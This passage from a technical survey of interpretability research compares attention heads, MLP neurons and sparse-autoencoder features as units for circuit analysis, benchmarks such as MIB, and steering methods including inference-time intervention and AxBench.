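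None of the earlier evidence meets this standard, since redundancy would produce similar results. The Lorsa head for induction on "you" is split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M, but each is an induction head that one can understand separately. Even without superposition, a feature restricted to either head would miss about half of what the pair writes. The two-layer result has a similar weakness, because both layers read from the same residual stream and may receive much of the same information.

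It is easier to show that a head is polysemantic, and Luger and colleagues propose a test for the head that handles years, long words and line breaks. Finding weights for three heads, each with one of these behaviours, that together reproduce the original head's output would show that the behaviours are separable. They present this as an open problem.

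## Measured comparisons of heads, neurons and features

Case studies show what researchers can learn from a unit when it works, but they tend to use different tasks, models and scores. Several other studies evaluate different units on the same test. Most compare whole components, MLP neurons and SAE features, and they rarely consider attention heads separately from MLP blocks.

### Consistency and specificity

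A faithful circuit can still be a poor description of how a model does a task, because its units may change from one example to the next or the model may need them for every task. Li and Subramani measured both problems in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

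For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit and took the top tenth as the circuit $C_i$ for that example. The task circuit $S$ contains the units that appear in at least half of these circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If 18 of the 24 units in an example's circuit also belong to the task circuit, that example counts as 75%.

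To measure specificity, they zero-ablated one task circuit at a time. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the percentage points of accuracy that the model loses on task $A$ without the circuit for task $B$. With $T$ tasks, the specificity gap is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 90 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 60 points on average. The gap is then 30 points. A gap of zero means that ablating a task's own circuit hurts the task no more than ablating the other circuits does on average.

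A third score, necessity, measures how much more accuracy the model loses without the task circuit than without an equal number of randomly chosen other units of the same type. This difference is expressed as a share of the model's normal accuracy. Li and Subramani computed everything with two attribution methods, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) and RelP (relevance patching), a faster method explained later in this section.

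| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Component circuits are therefore consistent but barely specific, while neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent. Mean ablation showed the same contrast, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. IOI was an exception because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

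A model can reuse components heavily without having learned a method for the task. Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through training and found that reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, when the model still performed near chance on addition, ARC and the colour questions.

### Mostly MLP blocks

The component results are weaker evidence about attention heads than they seem. Under EAP-IG, MLP blocks made up 93.5% of the circuits in one Gemma 2 model and 98.5% in the other. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 MLP blocks, the circuit for an addition prompt had on average 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 heads. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so high reuse and high overlap between tasks are almost unavoidable. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI could even be identical. Removing nearly every MLP block would probably ruin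 performance on any task, whatever the blocks do.

The necessity scores need a control set with as many MLP blocks as the circuit, all from outside it, but no such set exists when the circuit contains about 24 of the 26 blocks. This weakens the evidence that the Gemma component circuits matter more than other components. It doesn't affect the specificity gap, which uses no control.

The Llama and Qwen models give a better test, since heads made up half to three quarters of their EAP-IG circuits. Their average gaps were still only −0.6, 0.2 and 2.7 points. But each circuit in Llama-3.2-3B included more than half of that model's MLP blocks. Li and Subramani don't report a gap for heads alone, so their result doesn't show that a heads-only circuit, like the one Wang and colleagues mapped for IOI, would be equally unspecific. RelP, which selects more heads in the Gemma models, gave gaps of 13.1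 and 13.7 points there and close to zero in the other three models. That may mean heads are more specific than blocks, but the necessity of these circuits was only about 0.1, so they explain little of the behaviour.

Three heads and 14 MLP blocks appeared in all six task circuits of Llama-3.2-3B. One of the heads puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in inactive heads. Another attends to whichever tokens matter for the task, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in IOI. Like the multiple-choice head that Luger and colleagues examined, it may perform one general function that looks different in each setting.

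Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium uses 78% of the heads in its IOI circuit when it does a task about coloured objects, and took this as evidence that the two tasks share a method. Li and Subramani reply that the model may need such components for every task, and that comparing two related tasks can't reveal this.

To find components specific to one task, Li and Subramani kept only those that appear in the circuit for every example of a task, then compared the tasks in pairs. Ablating components that were in the addition circuit but not in the other task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

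### SAE features behave like neurons

In an appendix, Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, replacing the residual stream after each layer with an SAE's features plus its error. They call the evidence preliminary because it comes from one model.

Features were more consistent than neurons on average, with 17.3% reuse against 9.4%. Most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Without addition, the averages would be about 13% and 10%. Components reached at least 91% on every task.

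Features were also about as specific as neurons. Specificity here is the gap between the accuracy lost when a task's own circuit is ablated and the accuracy lost when another task's circuit is ablated. The gap averaged 28.3% of a task's normal accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Ablating the feature circuit for addition reduced the model's accuracy on addition to zero. On the colour questions and the two parts of ARC, ablating a task's own circuit removed 55% to 72% of accuracy, but ablating another task's circuit still removed 26% to 31%.

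IOI shows why feature circuits can differ between examples without being wrong. Ablating the 256 features shared by most examples left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each example's own top features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A feature for "Mary" can't be part of the circuit for a sentence about Anna and Paul, even if the model processes that sentence the same way as one about Mary. Low feature reuse may therefore reflect differences in content rather than in method.

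The feature circuits did similar damage with about a tenth as many units, an average of 226 features against 2,242 neurons. Much of this difference comes from the selection rule. The top tenth of all neurons is about 24,000 units per example, whereas the feature circuits used the top tenth of only those features whose activation differed between the two prompts, a far smaller number. The similar damage from so few features is still informative, but it doesn't show that a neuron circuit has to be ten times larger.

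The inconsistency probably doesn't come from too small a dictionary. With SAEs four times as wide, reuse stayed the same for IOI and the colour questions and fell slightly for addition.

### Why neuron circuits used to look so large

Marks and colleagues found that neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement needed many more units than feature circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the method largely caused this difference. They ran the same four kinds of sentence through Llama 3.1 8B and made two changes.

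The first change was to treat the MLP's hidden activations as the neurons. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden coordinate separately, so rotating the hidden space would change what the block computes. Earlier comparisons had instead treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons, but that output is a vector in the residual stream, whose axes have no special role. When both kinds of circuit were scored with integrated gradients, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, though they still needed somewhat more units than SAE circuits.

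The second change was to replace integrated gradients with RelP. In these experiments, integrated gradients took ten backward passes, while RelP took one. RelP computes the gradient through a modified copy of the model in which the nonlinear steps have become linear for the prompt at hand. For a unit with value $v(x)$ on the original prompt and $v(x')$ on the counterfactual, the score is

$$\text{RelP}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{linear}}}{\partial v}$$

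where $m_{\text{linear}}$ is the output measure in the modified copy. The copy gives the same output as the model but treats the attention weights and normalisation scales as constants. The nonlinear function in Llama's MLP blocks is $u \cdot \sigma(u)$, where $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1. RelP holds $\sigma(u)$ at its current value, so the slope is simply $\sigma(u)$. This helps near $u = -1.3$, where the function reaches its minimum. Its true slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient would give no credit to anything that acts through it, but $\sigma(u)$ is still about 0.2.

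RelP also needs a correction for Llama's gated MLP blocks, which multiply two projections of the input. If the projections are 3 and 2, their product is 6. The gradient with respect to the first is 2, so its contribution is 3 × 2 = 6, and the contribution of the second is 2 × 3 = 6. Without a correction, the contributions would total 12, twice the actual output, and the total would double again at each further block. RelP halves the gradient at every such product so that the contributions add up to the output.

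With both changes, about 200 MLP neurons reached near-perfect faithfulness. Ablating only those neurons removed almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Neuron circuits caught up with SAE circuits because RelP only slightly improved circuits made of MLP-output SAE features and didn't improve those made of residual-stream features. The result held when the scoring method used only the original sentences, without counterfactuals. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, neuron circuits also came close to SAE circuits.

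The 200 neurons are sufficient only when the attention heads are intact. The units in this experiment are MLP neurons, so ablating everything outside the circuit leaves all the heads running, and heads have to carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb. The score therefore measures what the model regains after losing its MLP activations. A residual-stream circuit faces a harder test, because ablating the stream also removes what the heads wrote. The fairest comparison is with the SAEs on MLP outputs, which cover the same part of the model. The experiment also used only 40 test pairs for each sentence type.

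A list of neurons doesn't explain how they work together. Arora and colleagues scored the connections among the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 of those connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. A person can't read a graph that large, and they concede that even the neurons in a reasonably comprehensive circuit are too many to interpret easily.

The sufficiency of 200 neurons may be compatible with Li and Subramani's finding that recurring neurons cover only 4% of an example's circuit. An example's circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains 22,938 neurons, so 4% is about 900. A task could depend on a few hundred recurring neurons while most of the circuit, which is the top tenth of the model's neurons, had little effect and varied from prompt to prompt. Agreement sentences also all depend on the distinction between singular and plural, whereas the answers to science questions have little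 in common. The two studies used different tasks and models, so this is only a possible reconciliation.

### Dallas again, with neurons

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas case, where Anthropic had found an intermediate step through Texas features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a similar question and traced 257 high-scoring neurons. They picked out 23 of these by hand, using labels that a language model had written for every neuron, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups Anthropic had found with a cross-layer transcoder in a different model.

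Multiplying a group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, as one would expect if these neurons represent the intermediate step.

Some of the labels fit their neurons only loosely. The most important "Dallas" neurons respond mainly to Houston or to various places in Texas, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". The explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons in the trace, and the researchers had already excluded 12 more by hand. They also chose a separate multiplier for each group. The experiment shows that neurons can support the same explanation as transcoder features, but it doesn't establish that the explanation covers most of the computation.

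A test on the whole dataset gives stronger evidence. One neuron in layer 23, found without a feature dictionary, has a label about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing only this neuron's activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state for more than half of 50 questions. For example, the model answered "Texas" instead of "Austin", apparently having identified the state but not its capital.

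### Comparing methods for finding circuits

MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, has two tracks. The circuit track compares how well methods find the connections that matter for a task, and the causal variable track compares how well different units isolate a concept that the researcher has named in advance.

In the circuit track, a method produces circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The benchmark measures each circuit's faithfulness and plots it against circuit size. The main score is the area between this curve and the line at 1, so a lower score is better. For example, if faithfulness were 0.7 at every size, the score would be 0.3. A second score, the area under the curve, is higher for circuits that perform the task well. Like faithfulness, it can exceed 1.

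On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75 on the main measure (lower is better), circuits of whole components 0.38, and circuits of individual connections 0.03. Components did badly partly because the benchmark counts an included head as all of its outgoing connections, even if the task uses only one. This is a good reason to trace connections, but it doesn't justify abandoning heads, since the best circuits still consist of connections between heads and MLP blocks. The track has no results for SAE features.

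EAP-IG did best overall. Patching each connection individually, which measures its exact effect, did much worse on Qwen-2.5 0.5B (0.49) than on GPT-2 small (0.02). Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that even the exact effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together.

RelP's advantage on neurons doesn't seem to carry over to larger components. On Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues obtained an average score of 0.08 with it, no better than the simplest form of edge attribution patching.

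*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition based on the benchmark. Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods and reached an area under the curve of 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another noticed that a connection can help on some examples and hurt on others, so it recomputed the scores on resampled data and discarded connections whose sign was unstable. This gave some of the best results on the main measure, though often by only 0.01. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching. The leaderboard remains open to new submissions.

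### Isolating a variable

The causal variable track compares features more directly. Suppose a researcher thinks a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Replacing only the carry in the first problem with the carry from the second should change the model's answer to 32. The benchmark patches the chosen units in this way and counts how often the model gives the predicted answer.

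The benchmark compares several ways to choose the units within a vector, usually one from the residual stream. The simplest is to patch the whole vector. Another is to learn a mask that selects some of the vector's ordinary coordinates, using examples for which the right outcome is known. The same kind of mask can select SAE features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) goes further and learns new directions for the variable. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the patched vector is

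$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(r_i \cdot (h_{\text{cf}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, r_i$$

where $h_{\text{base}}$ comes from the prompt under study and $h_{\text{cf}}$ from the counterfactual. Training adjusts the directions until the patch produces the predicted answers as often as possible.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over layers. For the two multiple-choice tasks, the variables are the position of the correct option in the list and the answer's letter. The last three rows concern facts about cities, where the patch should change the answer when the prompt asks about the patched attribute but not when it asks about another.

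| Variable | Gemma: DAS | Gemma: coordinates | Gemma: SAE features | Gemma: whole vector | Llama: DAS | Llama: coordinates | Llama: SAE features | Llama: whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions, letter | 95 | 84 | 73 | 61 | 94 | 86 | 80 | 77 |
| Colour questions, position | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| ARC Easy, letter | 88 | 82 | 70 | 63 | 88 | 85 | 74 | 68 |
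| ARC Easy, position | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Addition, carry | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| City, continent | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| City, country | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| City, language | 62 | 54 | 53 | 45 | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |

In Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, SAE features did worse than ordinary coordinates in all 16 comparisons, by 1 to 14 points. When only the best layer for each method is counted, SAE features were ahead in three cases, each by one point. DAS was best everywhere except on addition in Gemma, where all the methods were at chance. Gemma splits numbers into single digits and Llama doesn't, which may explain the difference between the models. It is also possible that neither model uses a carry.

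Ordinary coordinates did surprisingly well, given that the axes of the residual stream have no special status, but a mask can combine hundreds of them and learns from known outcomes which to include. The result shows that some set of coordinates carries the variable, not that any single coordinate is meaningful. When Mueller and colleagues say that SAE features are no better than neurons, they mean these coordinates, not the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues studied.

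DAS has an advantage over SAEs because it learns its directions for the same variable that the benchmark tests. SAE features are learned without a target variable, such as a carry or a continent, and the mask can only choose among them. But DAS can't discover a variable that nobody has proposed, so it is better regarded as an upper reference point than as a competitor for exploratory work. The comparison between SAE features and ordinary coordinates is fairer because both use the same kind of mask, and the evidence against SAEs comes from that comparison.

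One team submitted two methods to this track of the shared task and, according to Arad and colleagues, achieved significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear projections. If non-linear methods continue to perform best, part of the reason may be that SAEs and DAS both assume a variable occupies fixed directions.

### When the site is a set of heads

For IOI, the benchmark uses the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had shown that these heads carry both a position signal and a name signal, but hadn't separated the two signals within the heads.

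Mueller and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts the logit difference from two signals, position and name. They then patched parts of the heads and measured the squared error of the model's predictions. They started by trying every way of assigning whole heads to signals. The best assignment matched heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 to position and head 8.10 to the name.

| Units | Error for position | Error for the name |
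|---|---|---|
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Coordinates of heads' outputs | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| DAS directions | 2.20 | 2.08 |

Assigning each signal to whole heads works to some extent, but splitting the heads' outputs works better. DAS reduces the error by 10% for position and 26% for the name. This is direct evidence that a whole head is too coarse a unit for these signals, at least when the researcher already knows what to look for. The published results don't include SAE features at this site.

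Makelov, Lange and Nanda tested SAEs on IOI in GPT-2 small in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). They first built a supervised dictionary, whose features correspond to known properties of the sentence, such as the names and their order. This dictionary approximated the model's activations well and allowed precise control of the model's answers, so it could serve as a standard for the SAEs. The SAEs had interpretable features for the task but controlled the answers less well.

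They also identified two reasons why an SAE can miss a property that matters. In occlusion, a property with a slightly larger effect on the activations overshadows another that the model also uses. In over-splitting, the SAE splits a property with just two values into many small features that are harder to interpret. Both could contribute to the SAEs' weak results in MIB, where a variable such as the position of an option may take up little of the vector or be spread over many features. The benchmark doesn't test either explanation.

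### Units of unequal size

Choosing the top 10% of each kind of unit removes very different amounts of the model. In Gemma-2-2B, 24 MLP blocks contain 221,184 neurons, or 92% of the total, while the average neuron circuit in Li and Subramani's comparison contained 2,242, or less than 1%. Some of the difference in specificity must come from this difference in size. As the neuron circuits grew from the top 10% to the top 30%, their average gap under EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. Conversely, when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit became specific in most models.

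A fair test would compare units at the same level of damage, or ablate the same number of neurons as whole blocks and as scattered individuals. Without such a test, the exact gaps shouldn't be treated as properties of components and neurons. The general contrast is better supported, because the gap for component circuits stayed close to zero from the top 5% upwards, with a few exceptions in the Gemma models, while neuron circuits remained specific at every size.

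The attribution method strongly affects which units end up in a circuit. For the same task, circuits from EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons, where 1 means identical. By comparison, EAP-IG component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. A claim that a particular component belongs to a task's circuit is therefore weak if it depends on one method's ranking. The contrast between kinds of unit is better supported because it appeared with both methods. In Gemma-2-2B, the two methods' results were also closely correlated across combinations of task and unit, at 0.92 for reuse and 0.87 for specificity.

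All these tests use short prompts, mostly with a known format, and score only the answer. When a model writes an essay or carries out a long calculation, it may combine units in ways these tests would not detect. Li and Subramani also point out that a larger model might have room for circuits that are both stable and distinct.

The results for SAE features also depend on the available dictionaries. In Li and Subramani's experiment, feature circuits could not include whatever the SAEs failed to reproduce, which at one layer was more than half of the variance. MIB likewise used the public SAE suites for Gemma and Llama. Neither study tried transcoders or cross-layer transcoders, so their results don't show whether the features behind attribution graphs would do better. They do put the burden of proof on proponents of new dictionaries. Arora and colleagues point out that the developers of cross-layer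 transcoders don't report testing their own tracing method on plain neurons, which would show how much the dictionary adds. The developers report only a comparison with neurons selected by activation.

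## Changing a model's behaviour through heads or features

An intervention that switches a model's replies from French to English succeeds if the replies are still fluent and correct and the model's other abilities are undamaged. This doesn't require knowing how the model chooses a language, so a head or feature with no clear meaning may work even when one that explains the behaviour well does not.

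### Shifting the outputs of selected heads

Li, Patel and colleagues introduced an influential method for heads in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They wanted models to answer more truthfully. For each head, they trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to tell true answers from false ones using the head's output, and they kept the heads with the most accurate probes. During generation, they shift the output of each of these heads by a fixed amount:

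$$z_h' = z_h + \alpha\, \sigma_h\, \theta_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ is the direction from false answers to true ones, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. A few hundred examples were enough to find the directions. The shifts raised the score of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's first LLaMA model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Stronger shifts also made the answers less helpful, partly because a model can avoid false statements by refusing to answer.

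The shift is the same on every prompt, so it amounts to adding a constant vector to the residual stream at each layer that contains a chosen head. The choice of heads limits which directions that vector can take.

### Scaling heads chosen for a concept

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, select heads for any concept that a vector can represent. The vector $v_c$ may be an SAE feature's direction, or the average activation on texts with the concept, minus the average on texts without it if such texts are available. Each head's score is the average cosine similarity between its output and $v_c$ on texts that express the concept. Su and colleagues keep the 3 to 10 heads with the highest scores and multiply their outputs by a number $s$, which changes the residual stream by

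$$\Delta x = (s - 1) \sum_{h \in \text{chosen}} h(x)$$

Setting $s = 0$ gives zero ablation, and setting $s = -1$ reverses the sign of each chosen head's output. Unlike a constant shift, the edit is large only where the heads' outputs are large. However, it scales everything the heads write, including content unrelated to the concept.

Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a head's output. A head that writes a vector of length 1 with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.9 along the concept's direction. A head that writes a vector of length 10 with a similarity of 0.3 adds 3 but ranks lower. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their selection doesn't establish causation and may include too many heads or too few.

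They tested four concepts in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, using SAE features for "dog", "San Francisco", "yelling" and "French". For each, they chose 5 of the model's 208 heads. Setting $s = -1$ suppressed the concept in their examples. The model replied in English to a French question, and when someone shouted at it in capitals, it recommended a more constructive approach. Repeating the selection in the base model gave 19 of the same 20 choices. At least for these concepts, chat training hardly changed which heads matched.

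They also tried to strengthen reasoning. They averaged activations on 100 questions from the test set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, without using the answers. They then scaled the top five heads by 1.4 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and by 1.2 in the Gemma 7B base model. Accuracy rose from 84.61% to 85.44% in Llama and from 54.36% to 56.71% in Gemma. Llama solved about 11 more of the 1,319 test problems, a small gain given that they chose the scaling factor by searching over several values.

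### Adding or clamping a feature

There are two common ways to steer with an SAE feature. One adds $\alpha v_i$, a fixed multiple of the feature's direction, at every token. The other, clamping, is the feature edit described earlier, with the new activation fixed at a chosen value $c$.

If the feature is inactive, adding with $\alpha = 10$ and clamping at $c = 10$ make the same change. If its activation is already 4, adding raises it to 14, while clamping sets it to 10. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made Claude 3 Sonnet bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. SHIFT, the method for removing a gender cue from a classifier, clamps features at zero.

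The right steering strength differs between features. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict it without running the model, using how close a feature's direction lies to its neighbours in the dictionary. Their measures partly predicted how much steering a feature needs, with absolute rank correlations of up to 0.55. In Qwen3-8B, the measures predicted only whether a feature could be steered at all. They also worked less well in deep layers, where many features needed more steering than the experiment allowed.

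### Features against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It used 500 concepts per layer, taken from published labels of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. For each concept, the steered model responded to ten general instructions, five used to choose the steering strength and five to evaluate it.

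A language model gave each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 1) = 1.5$. A single 0 makes the score 0, so a method can't do well by just repeating "San Francisco".

| Method | What it does | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average of all four layers |
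|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains small edits to the model's activations | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction both to detect the concept and to produce it | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
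| SAE feature | Adds the feature's direction | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction that best detects the concept | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

Clamping the SAE features instead of adding them lowered their average score to about 0.09. SAE features also did slightly worse than the difference in means, which needs only labelled examples and a subtraction, and which beat them on 59% of concepts. Prompting beat them on 95%, but it has an advantage here because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

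Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes scored 0.940 but were among the worst methods for steering. When they replaced each concept's labelled SAE feature with the one that best detected the concept in their examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. This casts doubt on choosing features for steering based on when they are active.

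### Choosing features that affect the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench used the wrong features. They give each feature an output score, which takes one forward pass to compute. They list the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most when multiplied by the unembedding matrix, then strengthen the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check how probable the highest-ranked of these tokens becomes.

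A feature in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B has an output score of 0.81 and promotes "hair". Moderate steering with it made the model continue "She saw" with a description of a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. A feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an output score of nearly zero. Weak steering with this feature had no visible effect, and strong steering produced "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Features in the first half of the model tend to detect tokens, and those in the last third tend to promote them. Few do both, so a label based on the texts that activate a feature often predicts its effect poorly.

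Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement in SAE steering on AxBench's concepts, but their runs without selection already scored much higher than the published figures.

| SAE steering in Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeated by Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

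At layer 31, three quarters of the improvement came from repeating the experiment, which Arad and colleagues suggest may be due to different instructions or an unstable judge. Feature selection alone raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Each concept is paired with one feature, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the test. The filtered SAE average covers fewer and possibly easier concepts than the averages for LoRA or ReFT-r1, so the remaining gap may be larger than it appears.

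In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled SAE features in Gemma-2-9B by matching them to tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches for each site they used. On several sites, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that tags such as "baseball" are easier to work into a text than AxBench's concepts. The LoRA score was measured on AxBench's concepts, so it isn't directly comparable with the features' scores.

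Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure for choosing strengths may also have helped. They based the choice on 15 instructions at a time, instead of the 5 that Wu and colleagues used. Both groups set a strength for each feature, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe this as a departure from AxBench. In their tests, dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so good labels may matter as much as the output score.

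Because of feature splitting, even the best single feature may be too narrow. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour often steer about as well, so adding them may help.

### Why activations don't determine effects

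An October 2026 study by Guo, Li and Chen, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explains why selecting features by their activity can fail. Suppose two coordinates of an activation vector are equal on every natural prompt, and the output equals the second. A regression of the output on the first coordinate has a slope of 1, but raising only the first coordinate by 1 leaves the output unchanged. In a different model, whose output equals the first coordinate, the same edit would raise the output by 1. No amount of data from natural prompts can distinguish the two models, because the edit changes one coordinate without the other, which never happens on those prompts.

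Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. No score based on activations and outputs can determine even the sign of an edit's effect unless the average edit is a combination of differences between observed activations, or one makes further assumptions about the model. This applies to correlations, differences between group averages and probe coefficients. In their data, almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside the span of the differences between observed activations.

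With access to the model's weights, one can instead use the gradient. Guo and colleagues take the attribution patching estimate of an edit's effect, averaged over prompts, and compare it with the change that a linear probe implies, which is the probe's slope times the average edit. The difference between the two has three sources:

- **Slope.** The probe fits one line across many prompts, but the model's response to a small change on a given prompt may be much flatter. If the answer is already almost certain, for example, strengthening a feature hardly matters.
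- **Other coordinates.** On natural prompts, a feature's activation rises and falls together with other features and other token positions. The probe credits the feature with their effects, but the intervention changes only the feature. A probe may also fail to read positions that the intervention edits.
- **Varying edits.** Ablation makes a larger change where the feature is more active, and the model may be more or less sensitive on exactly those prompts. Multiplying two averages misses this.

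Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. When they ablated single features, the gradient predicted the correct sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases with a nonzero effect, depending on the model. The probe did so in 17–35%, which is worse than guessing because a prediction of zero counts as a miss. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change from ablating the many features that are active only earlier. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the feature–task pairs had an effect according to the gradient but little or none according to the probe. Probes that averaged over all positions avoided most of these misses but still overestimated the effects.

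The distinction changes which features one would choose. Ranking by gradient put the feature with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 3 for a more elaborate activation-based score and 1 for the probe's slope. Sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient also had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe slope, in every combination tested. They had larger effects than sets chosen by the more elaborate score in three of the four models.

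These tests measure the probability of a known answer, so they don't show which features produce good text. The estimates had the correct sign for nearly all features when steering reached a feature's highest observed activation, but at five times that level, most were off by more than half. Arad and colleagues' output score is less exact, but it directly measures the effect of a strong intervention.

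The same concern applies to heads. Inference-time intervention chooses heads by probe accuracy, and Su and colleagues choose them by similarity to a vector, but neither criterion measures how the edit changes the model's output. If a head's output $h(x)$ is scaled by $s$, the gradient estimate of the average effect on an output measure $m$ would be $(s-1)\,\mathbb{E}[h(x) \cdot \nabla m(x)]$, which also accounts for the length of $h(x)$.

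### Side effects on fluency and other tasks

In AxBench, stronger steering always made responses follow the instruction less well, for every steering method Wu and colleagues used. In the later layers, it also made the concept more prominent, so the user has to choose a compromise between the two. In the earlier layers, too much steering made the concept less prominent as well. Among the methods that add a direction, ReFT-r1 offered the best compromise at every strength.

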